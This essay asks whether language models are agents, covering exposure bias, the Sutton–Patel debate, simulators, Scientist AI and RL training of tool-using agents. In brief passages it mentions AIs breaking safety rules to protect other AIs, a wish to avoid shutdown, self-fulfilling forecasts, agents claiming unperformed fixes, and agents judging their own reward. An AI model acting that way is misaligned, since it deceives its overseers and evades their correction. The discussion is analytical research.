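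A next-token predictor is trained on true text but generates by continuing its own text, which causes a problem called exposure bias. If the model had a 1% chance at each step of picking a token that no author in the training data would have written there, about 63% of 100-token texts would contain at least one such token. After that token, the model would be continuing a kind of text it never trained on.

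Generation has no log loss, because there is no true next token to compare with. Nothing in the basic setup replaces it.

| | Training | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Input | the true text so far | the text so far, including the model's own tokens |
| Output | probabilities | a token drawn from those probabilities |
| Does the output affect the next input? | no | yes |
| Score | log loss | none |
| Do the weights change? | yes | no |

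### Two tokens

A language in which every text has two tokens illustrates the effect of this difference. The first token is A in 60% of texts and B in 40%. After A, the second token is heads or tails with equal probability. After B, it is always C.

Let q be the probability that the model gives to A as the first token. If the model has already learned the second token's probabilities, its average loss per text in training is

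−0.6 log₂ q − 0.4 log₂(1 − q) + 0.6

The last term is the one-bit loss on a coin flip, multiplied by 0.6 because 60% of texts contain one. It doesn't depend on q, because the model's prediction can't change how often A appears in the data. The loss is smallest at q = 0.6, where it is about 1.57 bits. With this q, the model writes A 60% of the time when it generates text.

Now imagine an agent that writes its own first token and gets a higher reward the more predictable the second token is. Writing A costs it one bit and writing B costs nothing, so it should always write B. Other rewards lead to other behavior:

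| What earns the reward | Best probability of writing A |
|---|---|
| giving the true first token a high probability (pretraining) | 0.6 |
| one point for each correct guess of the true first token | 1 |
| a predictable second token in its own texts | 0 |
| two tokens that are each likely, in its own texts | 1 if γ is below about 0.585, otherwise 0 |

In the last row, the reward for each token is the logarithm of its probability in the language. A is the more likely first token, but an agent with a high enough discount factor prefers B because of the reward for the second token. So the discount factor matters again once the agent's outputs affect what comes next.

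Pretraining doesn't reward a model for making text easier to predict, though people sometimes suggest that a model trained to predict text must want predictable text and would write dull or repetitive text to get it. The lack of reward doesn't rule out a trained network that steers text this way, since networks can learn something other than what their designers intended, like the agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level.

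### Sutton's objection

Sutton made the best-known case against treating language models as agents in September 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. He argued that intelligence requires a goal and that a system without one merely behaves. Patel replied that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton answered that this isn't a real goal because it "doesn't change the world", since tokens arrive whether or not the model predicts them.

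Patel also argued that next-token prediction sounds like learning from experience, because the model predicts what comes next and updates on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not the world's response to what it says. A model trained this way learns what a person did in some situation, with the implication that it should do the same.

During training, a next-token predictor receives a score for each prediction, but the next token comes from the data whatever the model predicts, so that token is an observation. During generation, the model's output becomes the next token, so the token is an action, but the model receives no score for its choice. Sutton's textbook definition requires reward and actions in the same loop, and a pretrained model never has both, except in the limited sense that a prediction affects its own score.

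That thin sense has some weight, because researchers count bandits as part of reinforcement learning, and in a bandit, too, an action affects only the reward. Patel similarly described pretraining as "very short-horizon RL" because the model makes a guess and finds out whether it was right. In the two-token language, this description works only if the action is the whole list of probabilities, because a learner that had to guess one token and got a point for being right would always guess A.

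Sutton also rejects the comparison because of how language models are trained. In lecture slides on experience in AI, he doesn't count supervised learning as experience because it relies on special training data, but he does count predictive learning. A language model's training data contain the right answer for every step, and Sutton told Patel that no such data are available in ordinary life. An infant waving its arms, for instance, receives no examples of the correct way to wave them.

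### Learning within the context

Sutton also claimed that language models aren't surprised by anything and don't change when a user replies in an unexpected way. Patel objected that models do adjust within a single text, for instance by abandoning a bad approach to a math problem and trying another.

In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), an essay written shortly after the interview, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that he thought Sutton "didn't fully react" to this point. Karpathy calls learning within the context a form of adaptation and gives the example of a prompt whose few solved problems help a model solve the next one. Programs can also keep notes in files and put them back into the context later.

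A small experiment in Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) shows how this can arise from prediction alone. Andreas generated 10,000 documents of ten statements each. A third of the simulated authors believed only the statements in set A (A-type), a third believed only those in set B, and a third believed everything in both, even when the statements contradicted each other. The documents didn't label the author's type. If the sets are equally large and don't overlap, one statement from A raises the probability that the author is A-type from 1/3 to 2/3, and four in a row raise it to about 94%. A single statement from B then reduces it to zero.

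After the model was trained, a simple test on its internal activity at the fifth token identified the author's type 98% of the time. If each token is one statement, this is close to the best possible accuracy, because one in 16 authors who believe everything will start with five statements from the same set. So an unexpected statement changes what the model predicts without changing its weights.

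In Patel's later interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy suggested that learning within the context may work like training on a small scale. He recalled work in which researchers trained a network on points on a line and found signs in its weights that it was fitting the line by gradient descent, the step-by-step correction that also trains networks. He stressed, though, that nobody really knows. Patel said that the weights of one version of Llama 3 hold about 0.07 bits for each token of training text, while the model's working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, some 35 million times as much.

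This answers the claim that language models don't change when something unexpected happens. Their behavior depends on their history, which is all that the function λ requires. Sutton could still object that the adjustment is lost when the context ends, unless a program saves it. A more basic objection is that none of this gives the model a goal. The model in the experiment gets better at predicting the author, but it doesn't prefer one kind of author over another.

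Patel and Karpathy also defend pretraining as preparation for reinforcement learning, because a pretrained model sometimes gives sensible answers that can be rewarded. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" and points out that a newborn zebra can run within minutes, which it can't have learned by trial and error. Sutton replied to Patel that knowledge can't be prior knowledge unless there is some truth for it to be about, and that methods built on human knowledge have always lost in the end to ones that learn from experience. This disagreement is about how to build an agent, and it would remain even if everyone agreed that a pretrained model isn't one yet.

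### What the next token records

Sutton's claim that the next token is what to say holds for only some tokens. Suppose someone trains a model on thousands of pages recording everything that happens to the can-collecting robot, in the form "high, search, 2, high, search, 2, low, recharge, 0, high". The model learns the robot's policy, such as recharging after "low", by predicting the tokens that are commands. The other tokens are rewards and battery levels, which the environment determines and no person chooses. Predicting them teaches the model about the environment, for example that a search on a high battery leaves it high 80% of the time.

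Predicting ordinary text also mixes predicting what people say with predicting what happens. The word after "I dropped the glass and it" usually reports what happened to the glass. Sutton would reply that a model trained on such sentences learns what people say about glasses, and people can be wrong. That is fair for web text, but the robot's log contains measurements.

The model's role during generation depends on what supplies the other tokens. If a real robot reports its battery level and carries out the commands that the model writes, the model acts as the agent. If a person types the commands and the model writes the battery levels, it acts as the environment. If the model writes everything, it simulates both the robot and the office.

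None of this makes the model pursue cans. If half the logs come from the careful robot and half from the reckless one, the model will continue a new log that starts with "low" by writing "recharge" half the time and "search" the other half. The rewards show that recharging is better, but the model minimizes its loss by matching the proportions in the logs.

### The simulator view

The imaginary robot illustrates a third position, that the model isn't an agent but can produce agents. A writer called janus proposed thinking of such models as simulators in 2022, and Shanahan and colleagues developed the idea. They define the simulator as the pretrained model together with autoregressive sampling and a user interface, and they call the characters it produces simulacra. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has "no agency of its own."

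janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern everything a student does during an exam. If the student fails, nobody concludes that the laws of physics don't know the subject.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate their view with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A person playing fairly picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a language model generates each answer to fit the earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. The model doesn't store a chosen object, though it could write one down in a hidden note at the start.

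Andreas reaches a similar conclusion from the artificial documents. When the trained model wrote its own, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the other 36% only with an author who believed everything. No single author writes like this, so Andreas concludes that the model as a whole isn't an agent with something to communicate. But the model could still act like one of the authors. When Andreas set its internal state to the average for A-type documents, 89% of the statements it wrote came from A.

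Andreas describes similar evidence from a model trained on real text, the 82 million Amazon product reviews that Alec Radford and colleagues used in 2017. One unit in the network indicated whether a review was positive with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the model wrote. This supports the idea that a model represents something about an author and uses it in writing. Andreas acknowledges that real models do this less cleanly than the small model, since they often contradict themselves within a single text.

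The word "simulator" can mislead if it suggests that the model replays the process that produced the text. A person can multiply 89 by 97 and then write "8633 = 89 × 97". To continue "8633 =", a model has to find the factors, which is harder than multiplying them. So predicting a person's text can require abilities the person didn't use. This weakens the comparison with role-play, but it doesn't show that the model has goals.

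*AI Safety* (2026) suggests that models may pick up human drives by imitating human text, and that this could explain cases in which AIs broke safety rules to protect other AIs. If so, the drive belongs to a character, as the simulator view predicts. But a drive that had become part of the model itself might produce the same behavior in any one case. Researchers can tell the two apart by varying the character. A wish to avoid being shut down should disappear when the model writes as a character who doesn't mind, unless the wish is the model's own. Most of the systems that have shown such behavior also had further training, so they are poor evidence about pretraining alone.

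Shanahan and colleagues concede that if a character can send emails or use other tools, the difference between acting for itself and merely playing such a part becomes "a little moot." An email has the same effect either way. They also note that AI researchers commonly use "agent" for any software that observes an environment and acts on it in a loop. A chatbot does this, but they deny that it acts for itself.

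### Predictors that are not agents by design

Some researchers want to build predictors that stay non-agentic however capable they become. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities but would not pursue goals in the world. It could help scientists, and it could check AI agents' actions by estimating the harm those actions might do.

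They consider the objection that predictions can change what they predict, as when an election forecast affects the result. Or suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing this month, but if a trusted system publishes a forecast above 50%, customers will withdraw their money and the chance will rise to 95%. Forecasts of 20% and 95% would both be accurate. If engineers trained the system on the outcomes of its own published forecasts, its average log loss would be about 0.72 bits when it forecast 20% and 0.29 bits when it forecast 95%. Like the agent that always writes B, but with worse results, it would learn to forecast 95% and so make the bank likely to fail.

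Bengio and colleagues propose having the system predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. For the bank, this gives 20%. The method works less well when a forecast makes itself false. If a popular system predicts that a road will be empty because it would be empty without the forecast, so many drivers may take the road that it fills up. The system isn't trying to fill the road, but its advice is still bad.

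In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require that a predictor's training depend only on a fixed set of data and prior assumptions, and never on what happens after somebody uses a prediction. The predictor can still affect the world, but nothing in its training selects it for doing so.

Ordinary pretraining on a fixed collection of documents comes close to meeting this requirement, but a company's wider practices can violate it. Suppose a company trains several models, each on text that an earlier model partly wrote, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. In the two-token language, a perfect predictor has an average loss of 1.5 bits on texts that start with B half the time, compared with 1.57 bits on the original texts. The company would favor a line of models that write B more often, although it never rewarded any model for that.

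The system proposed in the 2026 paper also aims to avoid imitating human drives. If a character in a novel begs not to be switched off, an ordinary model learns to write such sentences. The proposed system would record that a character in a novel said this and treat it as a fact to explain. Bengio and colleagues specify what this conversion of text must achieve but don't give a finished procedure for doing it. Under assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous predictors are, they prove that training is unlikely to produce one. Their main argument is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training pushes it toward that.

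*AI Safety* doesn't claim that systems built around a pretrained next-token predictor would lack agency. Ordinary program code around the predictor would make the choices, and people could inspect that code. In one example, a program proposes installing a software patch, and the predictor estimates what would happen if the program installed it.

### If the outputs had other effects

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would act differently if its actions affected the world in some other way. In training, a prediction affects only the loss, so that is the only effect we can change. Suppose an engineer swaps two of the network's outputs, so that the number it used to produce for token A now counts as its prediction for token B. Further training would adjust the weights until the network gave the right probabilities again. The training process therefore passes the test, although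 its only goal is to reduce the loss on its training data.

Now suppose the model is generating text, and we change the two-token language so that A is always followed by C and B by the coin flip. An agent that wanted a predictable second token would switch from B to A. The pretrained model, with its weights fixed, would still write A 60% of the time. Retraining it on texts in the new language would change only its predictions for the second token.

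A character can adapt when its actions start to have different effects, even if the model writing it does not. Suppose that in a story, somebody has rewired a robot so that "left" makes it turn right, and its clever pilot has just noticed. A good model will probably have the pilot say "left" to turn right, because people in its training text adapt in such situations. If the story is about a pilot who never notices anything, the same model will have the pilot keep giving the wrong command.

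The verdict depends on what the definition of an agent requires:

| Requirement | In training | In generation |
|---|---|---|
| a function from histories to action probabilities | met, if a prediction counts as an action | met |
| a learner that chooses actions to increase a reward | met by the model and the training program together, in a problem where actions affect only the reward | not met |
| a goal that involves changing the world, as Sutton requires | not met | not met by the model |
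| a policy that would change if actions had other effects | met by the training process, for effects on the loss | not met by the model, but met by some characters |
| usefully predictable as something with beliefs and desires, as in Dennett's account | not usually | often met by characters |
| maintaining itself and setting its own norms, as Barandiaran and colleagues require | not met | not met |

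While it is writing, the pretrained model by itself meets only the condition in the first row, which a broken thermostat also meets.

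## Where is the agent when a language model is trained by reinforcement and given tools?

Companies usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which supplies the reward that a pretrained model lacks. The kind of training determines what the model can observe and affect.

### From one reply to many turns

In learning from human preferences, people compare replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they would prefer. The language model then writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends without anyone answering the reply. A model planning somebody's holiday therefore can't learn to ask about the budget first, because it never gets to use the answer. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, argue that this kind of training can't teach a model to seek information over several turns. If the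 whole reply is one action, the problem is a bandit, and *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls it a "degenerate" MDP.

Reasoning training has the same shape, but a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing the result of a math problem with the correct one. The model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each problem several times and compares the attempts. As Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, each attempt gets an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the others:

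advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right attempts an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so even a good step in a wrong answer gets a negative advantage.

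In many-turn training, the model's reply can contain a command. A program runs the command and returns the result as text, and the model writes another reply. The reward often comes only at the end, for instance if the finished code passes its tests. The model's output now changes something besides its own text. Because the model's input leaves out some things that matter, such as the contents of files it hasn't opened, researchers usually describe the problem as a partially observable MDP.

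| Setting | Observation | Action | Reward | Outside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human preferences | the prompt | one reply | the reward model's score | the reward model |
| checkable answers | the problem | reasoning and an answer | usually 1 if the answer is right | the checking program |
| many turns with tools | the task, then the result of each command | a reply, with any command in it | usually success at the end | the tools, the computer and the checking program |

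### Tokens or turns

The table treats a whole reply as one action, but a designer can also treat each token as an action. For single replies, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) uses the two descriptions interchangeably.

Whether an action is a token or a whole turn matters when rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that comes 300 tokens after the model starts a reply has a weight of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, at the start of the reply if each token is an action. If the whole turn is an action, the weight is 0.99. If the reward comes after ten such turns, the weight is less than a trillionth with token actions and about 0.90 with turn actions. Switching from pedal decisions to muscle decisions had the same effect on the driver in an earlier section.

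A designer can avoid the shrinkage by setting the token discount to 1, but 3,000 token choices still share one reward at the end. Zhou and colleagues found that one token-level method took more than ten days to converge on a task, while imitating the successful attempts took less than a day.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make a different objection in *Turn-PPO*. Within a reply, each new state adds one token that the model wrote, but between replies the state may grow by a whole web page that it didn't write. The critic, a network that estimates how well things are going, has to learn one set of values for both kinds of step. *Turn-PPO* treats the entire reply as one action, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Li, Zhou and colleagues report better results with this method on a simulated shopping site and a box-pushing puzzle, while GRPO training often collapsed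 abruptly.

Treating turns as actions has drawbacks too. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ possible replies of 300 tokens, so a method like Q-learning can't search them all for the best one. A single score for each turn also doesn't distinguish between the parts of a reply, so if the model reasons well and then mistypes a product's name, the reasoning and the typing error get the same credit.

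### Using both levels

ArCHer treats both whole replies and single tokens as actions. In its shopping example, "search[queen-sized bed, black]" is one action for a high-level learner, while "search", "[" and "queen" are separate actions for a low-level learner. The high-level learner is a critic that estimates the value of whole replies and can learn from stored records of past interactions. The low-level learner writes the tokens. Its only reward comes at the end of each reply and is the critic's estimate of how much better that reply was than the model's usual one. ArCHer needed about a hundredth as much experience as methods such as PPO, a standard algorithm for training language models.

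The two learners have different environments. The high-level learner interacts with the shop, while the low-level learner gets its reward from the critic and can train without interacting with the shop. This resembles the can-collecting robot, whose steering agent received its instructions from the agent that monitored the battery.

Later methods pass credit between turns and tokens in other ways. *VAGEN* (2025) estimates an advantage for each turn, gives it to the last token of the reply, and spreads it back over the earlier tokens, with separate discounts for turns and tokens. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one critic to estimate values for both turns and tokens. The turn's advantage sets the average credit of the tokens in a reply, and the token advantages only redistribute credit among them. For example, suppose a turn has an advantage of 0.5 and its three tokens have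 advantages of 0.1, 0.4 and −0.2. The tokens' average is 0.1, so subtracting 0.1 from each and adding 0.5 gives final credits of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2.

Chen and colleagues set the token discount to 1 and the turn discount to 0.95. On four benchmarks, their method had a higher overall success rate than every alternative they tested. A model with 7 billion parameters succeeded on 95.5% of simulated household tasks and 76.0% of shopping tasks. A critic with only two of the original network's 28 layers did better than one with all 28, so the second set of estimates need not take much computation.

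Many 2026 systems still give every token in an attempt the same credit, as GRPO does. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as effective for bandit-like problems but harmful in long interactions.

### One command, step by step

Beechey and colleagues train a model to operate phone apps, and they start from the same formal definition of an agent as Abel and colleagues, a function from histories to action probabilities. They then divide that function into three parts:

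s = ψ(h), y ~ π(y | s), a = ξ(y)

Here ψ is a program that turns the history h into a text short enough for the model to read, π is the model, and y is the text it writes. The parser ξ is a program that extracts the command a from y.

Suppose an agent has to find out why a program crashes. The harness, the code around the model, combines the instructions, the task and the record so far into the model's context. The model writes a few sentences about the likely cause, followed by `cat log.txt`, a command that prints a file. The parser drops the sentences and keeps the command, which the harness runs. The harness then adds the file's contents to the context, and the model writes again.

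If the model writes "I have fixed the file" without issuing a command, the file doesn't change. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades agents partly from the server's log of tool calls, so an agent gets no credit for an action it only described.

The parser can be part of either the agent or the environment, like the program that shrinks an Atari picture. If it belongs to the agent, the action is the command, and two replies with different reasoning but the same command are the same action. If it belongs to the environment, the action is the whole text, and the environment uses only the command.

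### Leaving out what the model did not write

The record of an attempt contains tokens from both the model and its tools. Before the training program adjusts the model, it multiplies the loss at each token by 1 if the model wrote that token and by 0 otherwise. The list of these ones and zeros is called the loss mask.

Without the mask, training would treat the tools' output as the model's choice. Suppose the model lists a folder, the computer prints "report.txt", and the attempt later fails. Training would then make the model less likely to predict "report.txt" there, even though the folder contains that file. *Selective Rollout* (2026) adds that unexpected tool output can cause spikes in the size of the updates. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends building the mask while recording the attempt and checking that at least one token in it counts toward training.

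The mask separates the agent from its environment token by token. It also places user messages in the environment, since the model didn't write those either.

Predicting tool output is different from reinforcing it, however. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Mask the Environment*. Before reinforcement learning, trainers often have a model imitate 50,000 or so recorded attempts by a stronger model, and they usually mask the tool output there too. Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of a model in this way and another that also had to predict the output. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning, with the usual mask. This table gives the percentage of tasks that they solved on a test of work in a computer terminal:

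| Model and measure | Predicted commands only | Predicted output too |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, one attempt, before reinforcement learning | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| 4 billion, one attempt, after | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| 8 billion, one attempt, after | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| 8 billion, at least one success in 16 attempts, after | 23.6 | 27.0 |

The smaller model gained from predicting the output. The larger model became slightly less reliable on a single attempt but solved more tasks when given many attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that the larger model retained a wider range of possible commands, which helps when an agent can try again.

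In *ENVRL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning that also trains the model to predict the next observation and to identify which command led from one observation to the next. With GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 56.8% to 67.0% on the shopping tasks and from 72.8% to 77.4% on the household ones. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) warns that some tool output is mostly noise, and it reduces the penalty for failing to predict such tokens.

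So the mask must keep the reward from reinforcing or discouraging tokens the model didn't choose, but it needn't prevent the model from learning from the environment.

### Testing the parts by the control rule

Sutton and Barto put anything that the agent can't change arbitrarily in its environment. If we take the model to be the agent, their rule sorts the rest of the system like this:

| Part | Can the model set it to anything it likes? | Side |
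|---|---|---|
| the token it is writing now, including reasoning | yes | agent |
| text already in the context | no, in most systems it can only add to it | environment |
| a summary the model writes of its own context | the wording, but often not the timing | mixed |
| a summary that another program writes | no | environment |
| the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | no | environment |
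| the harness, including the parser | no, unless it can edit the code | environment |
| the user | no | environment |

A sentence of reasoning is an action while the model writes it and part of the environment once it is finished. This matches the token-level MDP, in which every token the model has written becomes part of the next state. Actions that affect nothing outside the context can be useful because, although the parser drops them, they change what the model writes next.

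The rule works less well for the context window, which serves as the model's agent state. The harness that Beechey and colleagues built keeps only the most recent steps in the window. For some models, it also replaces the coordinates of each screen tap with a short description, so the record still makes sense after the picture is gone. The model can't control any of this, but people can't control how their memory works either.

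Beechey and colleagues plan to replace fixed memory rules first with summaries written by an outside model, and later with summaries the agent learns to write itself. Under the masking rule, a summary's tokens would count in training only if the model being trained had written them.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, draw a wider boundary: "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The context, the system prompt and the parser are then inside the agent, and the tools, the computer and the user are outside. This is close to what people mean when they say that a coding agent deleted their files.

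The same test scores can be explained differently depending on where the boundary is drawn. Li, Li and colleagues ran four families of models in eight harnesses, and the better harnesses scored up to 15.7 percentage points higher than a simple loop of reasoning and acting. If the agent is only the model, the same agent did better in an easier environment, but if the agent includes the harness, the higher score came from a better agent. The narrow boundary suits someone training the model, because only its weights will change, and the wide one suits someone choosing a product. Under either boundary, a score for the model alone is hard to interpret, because the harness can change it so much.

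### 3,300 small businesses

Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a large training study in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*. Its environments start as mathematical problems, such as how much stock a shop should order when storage is limited and demand is uncertain. An ordinary solver finds the best possible result. Then a language model invents a setting and writes tools that let an agent look things up and make decisions. This produced 3,300 environments for a few cents each.

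The agent never receives the problem's hidden numbers, such as the table of demand. It has a fixed number of tool calls, which it can spend on finding things out or on decisions that it can't take back. Its reward comes once, at the end:

r = (u − u₀) / (u\* − u₀)

In this formula, u is what the agent earned, u₀ is what a simple default policy would earn, and u\* is the most that someone who knew everything could earn. Negative results count as 0. If the default policy earns $100, the best is $300 and the agent earns $250, the reward is 0.75. No language model judges the outcome, so a persuasive final message doesn't raise the reward. The agent may not be able to reach a reward of 1, because it doesn't know everything.

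Shen and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on three kinds of problem. Its average score on five kinds rose from 0.204 to 0.815, and it also improved on all eight kinds that it hadn't practiced. They then compared interactive problems with versions that gave all the numbers in the prompt. The model was already fairly good at the mathematics, and they concluded that most of its room for improvement was in the interaction.

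Results outside these environments were more mixed. In a simulation of running an online store for a year, the trained model ended with 3.4 times as much money as the untrained one and never went bankrupt. On function-calling tests that focus on interaction, it gained only 2.84 points.

### Language models on the other side

The environments in that study run as ordinary code, but a language model can also serve as the environment directly. This is useful when the real system is unavailable, as a company's internal software often is, and only records of its past use exist.

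Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, built such a system without any training. One model acts, and another answers as the computer would. This is difficult because some actions have no immediate visible effect. Deleting `report.txt` may print nothing, but opening that file twenty turns later has to fail. Their system therefore keeps a separate record of the simulated computer's state. The second model proposes a response and any changes to the state, and a harness checks the proposal before accepting it. Across nine environments, this worked better than prompting a model to continue the record of the interaction. In two text games, the first model's actions were also more often valid when the researchers replayed them in the real game.

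When one language model acts and another simulates the computer, the second model's tokens are its own output but observations for the first. The training mask would therefore leave them out when the acting model is trained. The two models could be copies of one network, in which case the boundary between agent and environment would run between the copies. Shen and colleagues found that the model they trained could already write valid environments before the training began.

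Language models can also supply the reward. No simple program can tell whether an agent has carried out someone's instructions in a phone app, so Beechey and colleagues have a language model judge the screenshots. On 296 recorded attempts, the model agreed with human judges 90% of the time for English tasks and 89% for Chinese ones. They eventually want the agent to choose its own tasks and judge its own success, because an outside judge limits what it can learn. That would put the reward within the agent's control, which the textbook rules out, so the agent would probably still need some evidence of success that it can't alter.

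### Experience, and what happens when training stops

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI has so far learned mainly from human data, including text and people's preferences, and that the next agents will become superhuman by learning "predominantly from experience." The three kinds of training above move in that direction. In the first, the reward is a prediction of a person's opinion. In the second, it depends on whether an answer is right, and in the third, on what the agent's actions caused.

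Some replies to Silver and Sutton accept their direction but question the details. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) agrees that static data describe the past, but argues for learning from more than the reward. The results on predicting tool output support this. Sans is much more critical in *Entry #3*, and accuses Silver and Sutton of using speculative language and dismissing serious difficulties. Training in simulated shops is indeed far from learning in the open world. Sutton would agree, since in the Sequoia Capital podcast he calls relying on synthetic data a mistake because of the big world hypothesis. Khurram Javed adds there that people still have to decide which synthetic data are good. The study by Shen and colleagues weakens this objection a little, because a solver set the standard for success and the skills carried over to other tests, though those tests were artificial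 too.

Sutton's main complaint in the podcast is that language models don't learn after training, because "the weights never change" when people use them. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that assistants store memories about their users and learn within the context. Javed replied that new context changes the model's state, and that the model had already learned in training how to respond to different states. He compared this with people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to by watching their feet, which means changing a skill that had worked for decades.

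Updating the weights during use is hard because training on one new example can damage what a network has already learned. Cursor avoids this problem by combining data from many users, but Javed points out that an individual then can't teach a private copy anything. Sutton thinks the problem can be solved, partly by letting some weights change much faster than others.

Under the formal definition, any fixed policy is an agent, so a released model with its harness is one even if its weights never change. Van Duijn and colleagues also require an agent to use feedback to adapt its policy.

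Whether adapting through the context counts as learning depends on which fixed rules we compare it with, as it did for the robot that searched the kitchen or the lobby. If an assistant notes down its user's wish for short answers, we can say that it has switched rules or that it has followed the same rule, to act on its notes, all along. Under either description, Javed's comparison suggests that notes can help only with what the frozen network can do when it reads them, and that a skill it lacks may need a change in the weights.
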